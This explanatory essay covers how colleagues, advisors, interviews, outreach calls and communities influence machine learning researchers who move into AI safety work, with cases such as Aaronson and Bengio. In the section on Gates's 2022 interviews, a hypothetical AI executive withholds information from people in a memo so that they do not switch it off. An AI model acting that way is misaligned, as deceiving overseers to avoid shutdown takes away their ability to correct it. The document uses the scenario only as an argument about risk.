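# Peers, mentors and community ties in machine learning researchers' moves into AI safety

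## What switching to safety work means and how other people can affect it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most researchers in the field work on making these systems more capable. A smaller group works on keeping them under human control, and some of them switched from the larger group in mid-career. Researchers who explain such a move often cite a colleague, an advisor, a reading group or a community as one of the reasons. This is weak evidence that they would not have moved without those people. They may already have been heading toward safety work, or may have befriended those people because they already thought alike.

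### Safety work, capabilities work and the move between them

Safety work is research meant to keep AI systems controllable, honest and harmless. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon. Capabilities work is research meant to make AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on safety.

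The boundaries of AI safety as a field are not settled. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose counting every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They concede that people in the field tend to use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. This narrower use is closer to what most researchers mean when they say they have moved to safety.

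Switching means that an established machine learning researcher makes safety work the main part of their job. In *Switching to AI Safety*, Irpan (2024) describes a clear example from his own career. After eight years on the robotics team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, in the summer of 2024 he began winding down his robotics projects and joined its safety team.

A student who chooses safety work as a first field is making a different decision from a researcher who switches to it. Asya, who makes grants for the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gathered several stories about such students. In one, Adam arrived at college thinking that superintelligent AI would be frightening but would not come in his lifetime. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety student team, made most of his close friends there, met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at a retreat, and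 went through a mentored training programme at the non-profit Redwood Research, where he has worked ever since.

The definitions of safety and capabilities work depend on intention because results are harder to classify. A contributor to the online discussion *Critch on career advice for junior AI x-risk concerned* gives the example of making machine learning need less data, which looks like capabilities work but may be necessary for a system that has to learn human values from examples. Safety work can also advance capabilities. Irpan points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop and that uses people's judgements of a model's answers, led to ChatGPT. Switching teams can therefore change a researcher's daily work less than it sounds.

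Two overlapping communities recur in these stories. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It began largely with malaria nets and deworming, and according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* it now dominates the AI safety ecosystem, partly because it took up the problem so early. The rationalist community grew around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its interests are clear reasoning and, since early on, AI risk. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats these circles as a single "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. A researcher who makes a safety contact (a personal acquaintance who already does safety work) therefore often meets the community too. Some researchers keep their distance from it. Irpan had what he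 calls an effective altruism phase around 2015 to 2018 and still knows people from it, but he insists that caring about the research topic commits him to nothing else.

### A rule for when a researcher moves

Influences are easier to keep apart with a simple rule. A researcher moves when

$$V_{\text{safety}} + F + A > V_{\text{present}} + C$$

$V_{\text{safety}}$ is the value the researcher believes safety work has. $F$ is personal fit, $A$ is the approval the researcher expects for doing safety work, $V_{\text{present}}$ is the value of the researcher's present work, and $C$ is the cost of moving. All five are the researcher's own estimates and can be wrong.

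Irpan's account covers most of the terms. He worked through a chain of questions about whether AI might "wreck everything", put the chance at about 2%, and thought that was worth his attention ($V_{\text{safety}}$). Safety research in the early 2010s had struck him as too theoretical, but by 2024 much of it suited an experimentalist interested in how agents choose actions ($F$). Robotics had drifted away from the reinforcement learning he liked best ($V_{\text{present}}$). Someone he talked to about careers had decided against leaving robotics because research rewards specialists. Irpan took this argument seriously, but he expected part of his experience to carry over and believed he had enough of a safety net to fail ($C$). He hardly mentions approval, either because it mattered little to him or because it is the sort of reason people leave out.

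He also says, "I'm not sitting here crunching the numbers of my expected utility." The rule is a way to tally considerations, and people don't have to deliberate that way for it to be useful.

A more serious difficulty is that the terms affect one another. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, dates his own switch to the beginning of 2023 in *AI Safety Research*, but he had met the main argument years before. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on AI safety before publication, following the argument intellectually, and carrying on as before. At the time, he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He also thinks people push such ideas aside because it hurts to suspect that their life's work may do great damage. If he is right, a researcher who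 would find it hard to move can see less value in safety work for that reason, and can honestly report that the arguments seemed weak when the trouble was partly how hard they were to accept.

The rule's implications for influence can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a researcher assigns safety work 8 for its value, 3 for fit and 1 for approval, a total of 12. The researcher assigns 10 to the present work and 4 to the difficulty of moving, a total of 14, and so stays. A colleague whose arguments raise the value of safety work to 11 would change the decision, 15 to 14. So would a colleague whose job offer reduces the difficulty of moving to 1, making it 12 to 11, though the researcher's opinion of safety work would not have changed. An outsider would see the same move in both cases. A researcher who valued the present work at 16 would stay even if both colleagues had these effects.

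### What a personal tie can supply

Personal ties act on these terms by supplying information, access, approval or example.

Information mostly changes how valuable a researcher believes safety work is, and sometimes how well they think it would suit them. Nanda, who entered the field from university, writes in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* that he had accepted the rough argument that something smarter than people is scary, but had little idea what people in the field did all day. To find out, he usually asked people how, concretely, their research reduced existential risk, then put the answer into his own words and asked what he had got wrong. Unlike a book that presents the argument, the people he asked could correct his misunderstandings of it.

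A collaborator, a referral or a job makes moving easier. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows, because a stranger from the internet needs checking. The best numbers come from outside AI. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes in all subjects at one large university. After controlling for grades and many other factors, they found that applicants who changed field by an average distance had a chance of admission 0.80 percentage points lower, against a base rate of 15.0%. The gap was about 74% smaller for applicants with a recommender who published in the new field. This estimate is uncertain because it was statistically significant on both alternative measures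 of distance between fields but not on the main one. An applicant with such a recommender has also probably done some work in the new field already, so the committee may be responding to that work rather than to the acquaintance.

Other people's approval gives a researcher status and belonging, and their disapproval can threaten both. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what one feels towards a religious recruiter. A researcher surrounded by such colleagues needs either strong reasons to move or different people around them. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* goes further, holding that convincing arguments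 are the wrong tool for most machine learning researchers, who take their sense of what counts as responsible from social feedback. This is one observer's impression, and it fits poorly with Irpan's and Nanda's accounts, which are full of arguments. However, people who publish essays about their reasons are probably the ones who care most about reasons.

Seeing that someone else has made the move and come through it reduces what a researcher expects to lose, even if the actual losses stay the same. Nanda had worried that he needed settled views of his own before he took a permanent position. A researcher at OpenAI helped by telling him that he too had started without them and had formed them on the job. The person who sets the example doesn't have to offer anything or even try to persuade. For an established researcher, the useful example is presumably someone who had as much to lose, not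 a 22-year-old who went straight into safety work from college.

### Contact and independent reasoning

Social contact and independent reasoning can both contribute to a researcher's move into safety work. A conversation can start someone's reasoning, replace it, or only provide an opportunity to someone already convinced. Researchers therefore don't divide neatly into those whom other people talked into safety work and those who reasoned their way there.

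- **Starting it.** Catherine, another entrant in Asya's collection, argued a good deal with friends in Oxford's effective altruism group who cared about AI safety, and grew interested through the arguments.
- **Replacing it.** In an illustration of Nanda's, he works on a problem because Alice thinks it matters, and Bob, who doubts Alice alone, joins in because two people now believe it.
- **Opening a door.** Max had decided in high school that human-level AI would come in his lifetime and needed careful handling, and a conversation at a 2022 retreat brought him a teaching post at a machine learning bootcamp, which led to an internship and a job.

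These cases differ in what would happen if the contact changed their mind. Catherine could still believe what she had argued through. Bob ought to give up his belief, since he has no other support for it. Max would still need the job, but not the friend's agreement. Real cases are less distinct, because a newcomer may begin by taking someone's word and slowly work out the reasons, as Nanda says he did.

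### Moves that cluster without influence

The counterfactual effect of a contact or programme is the difference between what a person did and what they would have done without it. This effect can be large, zero, or only a change in timing. One person Asya quotes would probably have ended up in AI governance work anyway, but says a grant and a fellowship made it happen much faster.

When several people who know one another all move to safety work, they may have influenced one another, but homophily, the tendency of people who are already alike to form ties, could also explain the moves. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, whose recent injuries lead them to become friends and also to change weight. Anyone who saw only the friendship and the weights might suppose that one had influenced the other. Safety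 researchers do tend to collaborate with one another. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found that 73.5% of the collaborations involving a safety researcher were with other safety specialists. But they looked only at papers on AI safety and AI ethics, so the figure leaves out ties to capabilities researchers, and it can't show whether co-authors were alike beforehand or became alike by working together.

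The other rival explanation is a shared event that moves many people at once, such as the release of ChatGPT. Within a month or two of the release, Bengio was increasingly impressed, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years. Other researchers were trying ChatGPT in the same weeks. If three colleagues in one laboratory had changed direction that spring, the release alone could account for all three changes, however much they had discussed it with each other. Observational data seldom settle such cases, because separating influence from homophily takes strong assumptions, as Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*.

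Most of the data are about people entering the field. The surveys that Asya's team ran in 2020 and 2023 covered employees of laboratories and safety organisations as well as promising people early in their careers, and the published results do not report separately on people who switched to safety work. The evidence on switchers is mainly first-person accounts, such as Irpan's and Bengio's, by people who chose to write about their move. There are few comparable accounts from colleagues who heard the same arguments and did not switch.

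Findings about entrants may not apply to established researchers, who have more work to give up than students do. Earlier research cited by Xiang and colleagues found that established scientists who change fields publish less successfully and are cited less, apparently because they leave their expertise, reputation and professional networks behind. A friendly reading group and an internship offer may be enough to persuade an undergraduate to move into safety, but not someone with fifteen years in another specialty.

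## Colleagues who already work on safety

A colleague can take a researcher from a first conversation to a new job in stages. The colleague suggests something to read, then a small project to do together, which may grow into a joint paper. Later the colleague can recommend the researcher for a post or, inside a large laboratory, help with a transfer. Each stage takes more of the researcher's time, but the researcher also learns more about whether the work suits them. A joint paper counts towards a career in the old field even if the researcher goes no further. A researcher who transfers internally, as Irpan did within Google DeepMind, at least keeps the same employer.

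Most of the evidence is about the first stage. Organisers can count conversations and survey participants afterwards, but nobody records the joint projects that colleagues discussed and never started.

### One conversation with a stranger

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. These interviews are the closest thing to a test of the effect of a single conversation. According to *Interviews*, the project's online archive, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and the other five on recommendation.

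Gates recruited the 97 participants by cold email, offering to pay them for their time, as in an academic survey. The email asked for their views on the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference sample replied, and that those who did were friendly, sociable people who had the time and wanted to talk about their work, to help, or to earn the money. Most participants were not senior. Their median age was about 30, and they included 38 doctoral students and only three full professors. Many were therefore closer to choosing a first field than to leaving an established one.

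The conversations took 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom. Gates asked about the benefits and risks of AI, described the progress since 2012, and asked whether AI would ever be general enough to do all present human jobs and, if so, when. Then came two arguments, both about an imaginary AI chief executive:

- **Misspecified goals.** People tell the AI to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimise, so a very capable system will end up pursuing something its designers did not quite intend.
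- **Avoiding shutdown.** The AI notices that its plans fail when people switch it off. It needs their approval, so it gives them a one-page memo with some of the information missing.

At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 accepted the argument about misspecified goals, and 58 rejected it. Only 95 responded, so at least 18 did both. Fifty-five people also accepted the argument about shutdown at some point. Common objections were that designers would not write the goal that way, that people would test and oversee such systems, and that ordinary AI development would solve the problem.

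Gates also asked many of them whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were possibly interested. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who had dismissed the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined said it was not their problem, they were not at the forefront of such research, or they wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems.

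Even a researcher who accepts the arguments for AI safety research may not have a specific problem to work on. A colleague in the same specialty can suggest one, but an interviewer who knows little about that specialty would find that harder.

### Beliefs and actions five to six months later

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to take a new action in their work. Gates did not email the other 11, who had already agreed to the release of their transcripts. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), they included the five recommended researchers, who were generally more senior. The follow-up therefore omits the people who would tell us most about switching to safety work.

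Both questions were yes-or-no, so there is no record of what the 12 people did. They may have read a paper, raised the subject with a student or changed a project. Their earlier answers make it unlikely that many of them were turning to alignment research. Seven had told Gates that they would not work on it, and the other five had given no answer. Almost all of the 12 had never heard of AI alignment before, so the most likely explanation is that the interview prompted small first steps among people new to the subject. Of the 13 people who had seemed interested, 11 answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. It is easy to tell a friendly interviewer that alignment sounds interesting, and doing so apparently predicts very little about later action.

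A "lasting effect on beliefs" is even vaguer, since someone who became more convinced that the worries were overblown could also report one. Among those who had accepted the argument about misspecified goals, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of everyone else. But those who had accepted it were more likely to report a new action (9 of 47, compared with 3 of the other 35). Both patterns were reversed for the argument about shutdown. The numbers are small, so these differences are probably mostly noise.

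The bigger problem is that Gates had no control group. The follow-up asked people whether the interview caused a change, so they had to guess what they would have done without it. If Gates had also paid similar researchers to discuss their own work for an hour, and 10% of them had later credited that hour with some new action, the arguments about AI risk would account for about 5 of the 15 percentage points. A control group would also have helped separate the interview's effect from that of outside events. In April 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. A researcher whose views shifted that spring because of DALL-E 2 could have credited the interview instead. Politeness may also have raised the figures, because the person asking had paid for the conversation.

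Self-selection limits how far the results generalise. At a 5% response rate, 100 emails lead to five interviews, which at the reported rates produce two or three lasting effects and less than one new action. Nobody knows how the other 95 people would have reacted to an interview. People who agree to talk to strangers may be easier to influence than people who don't reply. But Gates kept safety out of the invitation, so researchers could not sign up because of an existing interest in it. Most programmes advertised as AI safety programmes lack this advantage.

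Hardly any trait predicted who would be affected. The best predictor, which is hardly a trait, was whether people said, when Gates asked, that they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. Among the 50 who answered both questions, the rank correlation between that answer and a later report of a lasting effect was 0.49, and none of the 19 who had said no later reported a new action. Part of the correlation may come from people giving consistent answers. People who thought human-level AI was more than 200 years away seemed less affected. Working in computational neuroscience or biology correlated with reporting a new action (0.37), but this was one of hundreds of comparisons, with no correction for their number, and some will look strong by chance.

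A conversation with a colleague could have more or less effect than an interview with Gates. Gates thinks that, as in therapy, the relationship between two people affects how openly they talk, whatever the quality of the arguments. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates also suspects that the interviewer has to be fairly "in-group", and credits some of the interviews' success to friendliness, knowledge of AI, and time at Stanford and Berkeley. A colleague is already in the group and can return to the subject the next week. That should matter most with established researchers, who in Gates's experience have more developed views and need more back-and-forth to fit a new idea into them. But Gates paid researchers for an hour of their undivided attention, which few colleagues get.

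### Reading that machine learning researchers like

After a good conversation, the colleague has to decide which introduction to AI safety to send. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, gave several introductions to 28 randomly selected authors from the main machine learning conferences of 2021. The participants rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

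The participants liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, the most. Next were a talk by Gates about the interviews and an article by Sam Bowman, who studies language models, followed by pieces from John Schulman of OpenAI and Stuart Russell. The participants tended not to like the essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, although effective altruists admire both. In their written comments, they asked for empirical evidence and for material from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk.

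Gates and Burns concluded that machine learning researchers prefer technical material written for them, usually by other machine learning researchers. But the popular pieces also differed from the unpopular ones in other ways. Readers of the survey pointed out that Steinhardt's series hardly discusses AI risk before the last of its four posts, so participants may have liked it because it gave them little to dispute. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real research subject. The survey can't be used to test this guess because Gates and Burns did not ask participants whether anything had changed their minds.

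Another reader suggested showing people the same articles with the authors' names swapped. That would separate the effect of the author's standing from that of the content, but Gates doubted they would have the money or access to researchers to try it. Gates's own talk complicates the idea that only peers are persuasive, since Gates is not an AI researcher. But the talk was largely about what other machine learning researchers think, so the audience still heard its peers' views second-hand. Gates's name also appeared throughout the survey, which may have made respondents kinder, though Gates thought they seemed happy to criticise.

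If the preference is real, a researcher who has moved into AI safety is well placed to persuade former colleagues, because they are likely to trust the researcher's technical judgement and the researcher knows which evidence they take seriously. A newcomer who entered through effective altruism may do worse by recommending the essay that persuaded them. But if a researcher sends a sceptic only what the sceptic will enjoy, the sceptic may never see the claim that made the researcher switch.

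### Calls from Arkose

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered one-to-one calls to experienced machine learning professionals. Its figures are more relevant to career switching than those from the 2022 interviews because it sought out mid-career people, including professors and research engineers. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it spoke with 311 people, for 37 minutes on average. The caller explained the catastrophic risks, connected safety research to the person's specialty, and suggested jobs, grants or an expert to talk to. Only 4% of participants had more than one call.

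Arkose found many of these people by emailing conference authors, and 2.3% of those it emailed responded. Unlike Gates's interviewees, they were accepting a call from a safety organisation, so they were probably already more curious about AI safety. Even so, Arkose judged that 46% of the people it reached this way had no prior knowledge of it.

When Arkose asked for feedback straight after the call, 52% responded, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If the call did nothing for the rest, the share falls to about 41% of everyone asked. The answers are mostly forecasts, because people gave them before they had time to act.

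Most of the claimed effect was on timing, and the acceleration was usually small. Among Arkose's first 86 responses, 61.6% expected to be involved up to three months sooner, 13.9% expected to be involved three to twelve months sooner, and 3.5% (three people) reported a significant change of trajectory. That last group was still three people when Arkose had 115 responses.

There is less evidence about later stages. Arkose sent another form after six months, and had received 12 replies to it at the time of the 115 responses. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they otherwise wouldn't have. These actions are much more substantial than a change in belief, but people who had done something had more reason to fill in the form. Of 14 people who gave feedback on an introduction to an expert, nine had spoken with the expert when Arkose asked six weeks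 later, and all nine found the connection valuable or extremely valuable. Arkose has not published how many participants changed jobs, citing their privacy.

On its calls, Arkose found it useful to stress, especially to academics, that safety is a serious field, that top conferences publish the work, and that funders pay for it. With professors, it often went through grants that were open at the time. Besides informing researchers, the calls in effect made it easier for them to move into safety and gave them reason to expect more approval if they did. Some of these researchers already found the risks plausible.

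Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. Funders gave it little or no feedback, but it guessed that they may have feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off. Arkose had also acknowledged that changing direction in mid-career might be too much to ask with support that seldom went beyond one call and some emails.

### How Scott Aaronson came to OpenAI

A personal invitation contributed to Scott Aaronson's move into AI safety. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, known for his work on quantum computing. In June 2022 he announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. He had known about the case for worrying about AI since about 2005 but had kept it "at arms' length". He thought that even if the danger was real, nobody knew enough about future systems to do anything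 useful about it.

Aaronson's move into alignment began when several readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on it. He treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and replied that he would need a technical question he might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. After intensive conversations with Leike, others at OpenAI and other people in AI safety, Aaronson decided he was serious.

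Among other things, these contacts gave Aaronson information, mainly about whether his expertise fit the field. Safety researchers were even keener than he was to use complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to help check the behaviour of a powerful AI. Years later, in a comment under *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* (2025), he recalled what Ilya Sutskever and others had argued when he joined OpenAI. They said that in most of AI it is enough to try something and see that it works, but that when the concern is safety, people also want to know what they can prove, which is a theorist's job.

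OpenAI gave him access and let him work mostly from home in Texas, spend 30% of his time running his quantum computing centre, and return to his professorship afterwards. These terms made the move much less risky for someone with an established career.

The example was Paul Christiano, a former student who had worked with Aaronson as an undergraduate at MIT. Years before the invitation, the two wrote a paper unrelated to safety, on quantum money, a proposed currency that quantum physics makes impossible to forge. Christiano then left quantum computing for AI safety, bringing ideas from complexity theory with him, and helped start the safety group at OpenAI. By 2022, Aaronson could see that someone with training like his own had found plenty to do in the field.

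The influence of peer approval is harder to judge. Aaronson admitted that he had waited to work on AI safety until he could defend the subject to potential critics by pointing to DALL-E 2 and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He thought he had a principled reason, since he could think of almost no research programmes that had succeeded over decades against opposition from mainstream science, but he acknowledged that this might be self-serving.

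The timing makes it hard to give Leike all the credit. Aaronson had heard the arguments for some 17 years without acting on them, and he says the new AI systems made him even more optimistic than Christiano's work did. An invitation in 2012, before GPT-3, would probably have failed. Yet thousands of computer scientists saw GPT-3 and didn't move into safety, and Aaronson was only toying with the idea until Leike wrote. The message probably made a large difference, at least to when he moved. Bengio's change of mind, by contrast, began with ChatGPT rather than a job offer.

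Aaronson's interest in safety also continued after his recruiters left OpenAI. In *Openness on OpenAI*, written in May 2024, he named Leike and Sutskever, who had both just resigned, as the two central people who had recruited him. Although his two-year leave was about to end and he could easily have dropped the subject, he planned to turn part of his academic work towards it and called his 15 years of mostly avoiding it "a huge mistake". He had either been persuaded by the reasons for the work or found enough open problems to continue without his recruiters, and quite possibly both.

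Boaz Barak has a similar career. He is a Harvard professor who also works on theoretical computer science, and he works on alignment and safety as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. His official biography lists both posts but not how he came to join OpenAI, so it is unclear whether a colleague recruited him.

Aaronson has since become a contact in AI safety for other people. In 2025 he announced a grant from Open Philanthropy for students and postdocs at Austin to work on theoretical computer science motivated by alignment. Good Ventures, which funds work on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists the grant as $1.65 million over three years. Aaronson already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working in this direction, some of them closely with the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.

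## Advisors and senior researchers who change direction

A doctoral advisor usually has more influence over a researcher's choice of subject than a colleague does. Advisors approve thesis topics, often pay for the research, and write the recommendation letters students need for their next job. When an advisor takes up safety work, several students may follow or feel they have to. Yoshua Bengio's move is unusually well documented because he has described it several times since 2023. In October 2026 he publicly asked the researchers he had trained to act on his reasons.

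### Bengio's move, 2019 to 2025

Reading Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* in preprint made Bengio more aware that people might lose control of superhuman AI. But he still thought AI research was good for society on balance and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He was glad that other people studied AI safety. He also expected human-level AI to be so far off that it would work quite differently from current systems, which would make safeguards hard to design in advance. Aaronson waited to work on AI safety for much the same reason.

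Bengio was already working on the social effects of AI, focusing on harms he thought were near-term. His discussions with social scientists led to the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures. Those he found suggested that it was still far from "system 2" abilities, the slow and deliberate reasoning he had spent almost a decade trying to bring into deep learning. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at this. Bengio thought it likely that OpenAI had not fundamentally changed the design and had only used more computing power, longer training or better data. For over two years he had also been working on a new training method that might close the remaining gap.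 His research therefore gave him a reason to worry that most people who tried ChatGPT that winter did not have, since scale combined with a method like his might produce human-level AI quite soon.

Yoshua Bengio took all winter and much of the spring to adjust, according to a 2023 profile in TIME. In March he signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, he said he signed because of an "unexpected acceleration" and probably would not have done so a year earlier. He also started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

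Bengio's research changed more slowly than his opinions. In late August 2023, TIME reported that he still only intended to start moving towards technical safety research. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit. According to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, it began with $30 million to build "non-agentic" AI, systems that do not pursue goals of their own. Gates surveyed the interviewees after six months, which is too soon to tell whether an argument has failed. Six months after reading Russell's book, Bengio would presumably have reported a little more concern and no new action.

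### Colleagues' arguments and the systems themselves

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that for a long time he "minimized the arguments" of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe. He says he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT made this impossible. By his account, seeing ChatGPT changed his mind after his colleagues' arguments had failed to. The dates support this account, since he knew the main argument from 2019 to 2022, when the systems were weak, but changed direction only in 2023, when the systems were stronger and the argument was much the same.

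The colleagues may still deserve some of the credit, because evidence about AI progress is alarming only to someone who has a reason to think that capable AI would be dangerous. Roughly,

$$P(\text{danger soon}) = P(\text{human-level AI soon}) \times P(\text{loss of control} \mid \text{human-level AI soon})$$

Suppose Russell's book persuades a researcher that there is a 50% chance of losing control of human-level AI if it is built, but the researcher sees only a 4% chance of it arriving within 20 years. The combined probability is 2%, which is easy to ignore. If the release of ChatGPT then leads the researcher to raise the 4% to 90%, the combined probability becomes 45%. Another researcher, who never encountered the book's argument and puts the chance of losing control at 2%, ends up at 1.8% after the same release. Because neither the book nor the release has much effect alone, there is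 no good way to say what share of the change each one caused. These numbers are invented, except for the 90%, which is Bengio's confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

Bengio's two accounts differ in emphasis. In the 2023 essay, he gives more space to his honest belief that the danger was remote, though he admits to "somehow looking the other way". In the 2026 letter, he stresses motivated reasoning and says he felt he had no choice when ChatGPT came out. The essay is probably the better guide to how gradual the change was, since he wrote it within months of the change. By 2026 he was addressing people who might be deceiving themselves as he had, so he had a reason to dwell on self-deception.

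Neither text identifies a colleague who changed Bengio's mind. He ends the essay by thanking 15 people, including David Krueger, but doesn't say what any of them contributed, so they may have argued with him for years or only corrected a draft. He is much more specific about his grandson, then 20 months old, whom he thought about constantly. Bengio says he understood Russell's argument in 2019 but had not digested what it meant emotionally. Thinking about his grandson may have helped him do that in a way no colleague could have.

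### Hinton and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton, whom TIME calls Bengio's mentor, left Google to warn about AI a few weeks after Bengio first spoke out in March 2023. Bengio told TIME that they reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". If that is right, they most likely agreed because they were watching the same systems with similar expertise, not because one had persuaded the other.

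Hinton could still have influenced Bengio through what he said in public. Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May with explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. The reason is that computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people, who convey about 39 bits a second in speech. But Bengio had already signed the pause letter by then, so the talk can only have strengthened a view he was forming.

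Since leaving Google, Hinton has mostly been known for public warnings. He and Bengio have signed several open letters together, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, and Hinton used his Nobel Prize speech to call for urgent attention to AI safety. Nichols (2026) reports on another letter, from October 2026, in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. These warnings make the subject more respectable for young researchers, but unlike LawZero, they can't provide a project, a place in a research group or a salary.

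Hinton also taught Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever was recruiting Aaronson to work on safety in 2022, the year before Hinton left Google, so Hinton's public change of mind cannot have caused his former student's interest in safety. Sutskever may have influenced Hinton, but the order of events alone doesn't show that he did.

Russell published *Human Compatible* about three years before ChatGPT came out, so a leading researcher could take AI safety seriously without seeing a system that talked fluently. Bengio's first response to the book shows that such a researcher may still have little effect on an equally prominent one. The book probably had little effect on Bengio because he thought the danger was far off, not because of Russell's style, since the machine learning researchers in Gates and Burns's survey liked Russell's material better than most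 other material.

### What an advisor's move changes for students

When an advisor changes direction, a student may first notice that the subject has become safe to discuss. In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, Bengio says that before 2023 many people were worried about the risks but kept quiet because they feared being judged. A student in this position has already heard the arguments but needs to know that a month spent on a safety project will not make their advisor think less of them. The advisor's change of direction raises $A$, the expected approval in the rule from the first section.

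An advisor who knows a student's skills can suggest a thesis topic in safety that uses them, and older students in the group can share their code and become co-authors. This makes the move easier. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that his group was using the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and that such models speed up research on safety as well as on AI in general. A new student in a group like this can start from working experiments, which a student working on safety alone in a capabilities group would have to build.

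Recommendation letters from an advisor who has only recently taken up safety may help less at first. The recommenders who seemed to help in Xiang and colleagues' data had already published in the new field, whereas a recently arrived advisor has probably published little on safety and may know few of the people who hire. This matters little for Bengio's students, because he is so well known, but an ordinary professor's student might get a more useful letter from a collaborator who has worked on safety for longer.

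When an advisor changes direction, a first-year student can switch topics with little lost work, but a fourth-year student may have to discard two years of experiments or finish a thesis on a subject that no longer interests the advisor. Some students are therefore worse off after an advisor's move, even if they agree with it.

An advisor's power also makes a student's choice hard to interpret. If a grant for robotics runs out and a grant for interpretability replaces it, a student may change topic to keep a salary. Their publications would look the same as those of a student who was persuaded to switch. The difference should become visible after graduation, when the advisor no longer controls the money. A student who was only following the grant can then go back to robotics, though some will stay because they are now good at interpretability.

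An institute's researchers do not automatically follow its founder into AI safety. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio said the most frequent reaction at Mila came from people mostly worried about AI's present harms, such as discrimination. Most of Mila's researchers also have other supervisors, so although Bengio could make AI safety respectable there, he could not assign most of their thesis topics.

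### Postdocs who learn to patent

The closest thing to a test of advisors' influence comes from biomedicine. Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) asked whether postdocs take on their advisors' attitude to commercial science in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*. They followed academic scientists through their training and later careers, using patents to measure that attitude. When a postdoc whose advisor patents goes on to patent too, this is weak evidence of influence, because the postdoc may have chosen that laboratory out of an interest in business.

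Their answer is that people choose advisers "partially deliberately", based on the few things that matter most to them at the time. A young biologist might pick a laboratory for its research topic and its city, and discover only later that its head files a patent every year. The biologist is then exposed to a habit they did not choose. If researchers can measure what people based their choice on, they can adjust for it and treat what remains as the adviser's influence.

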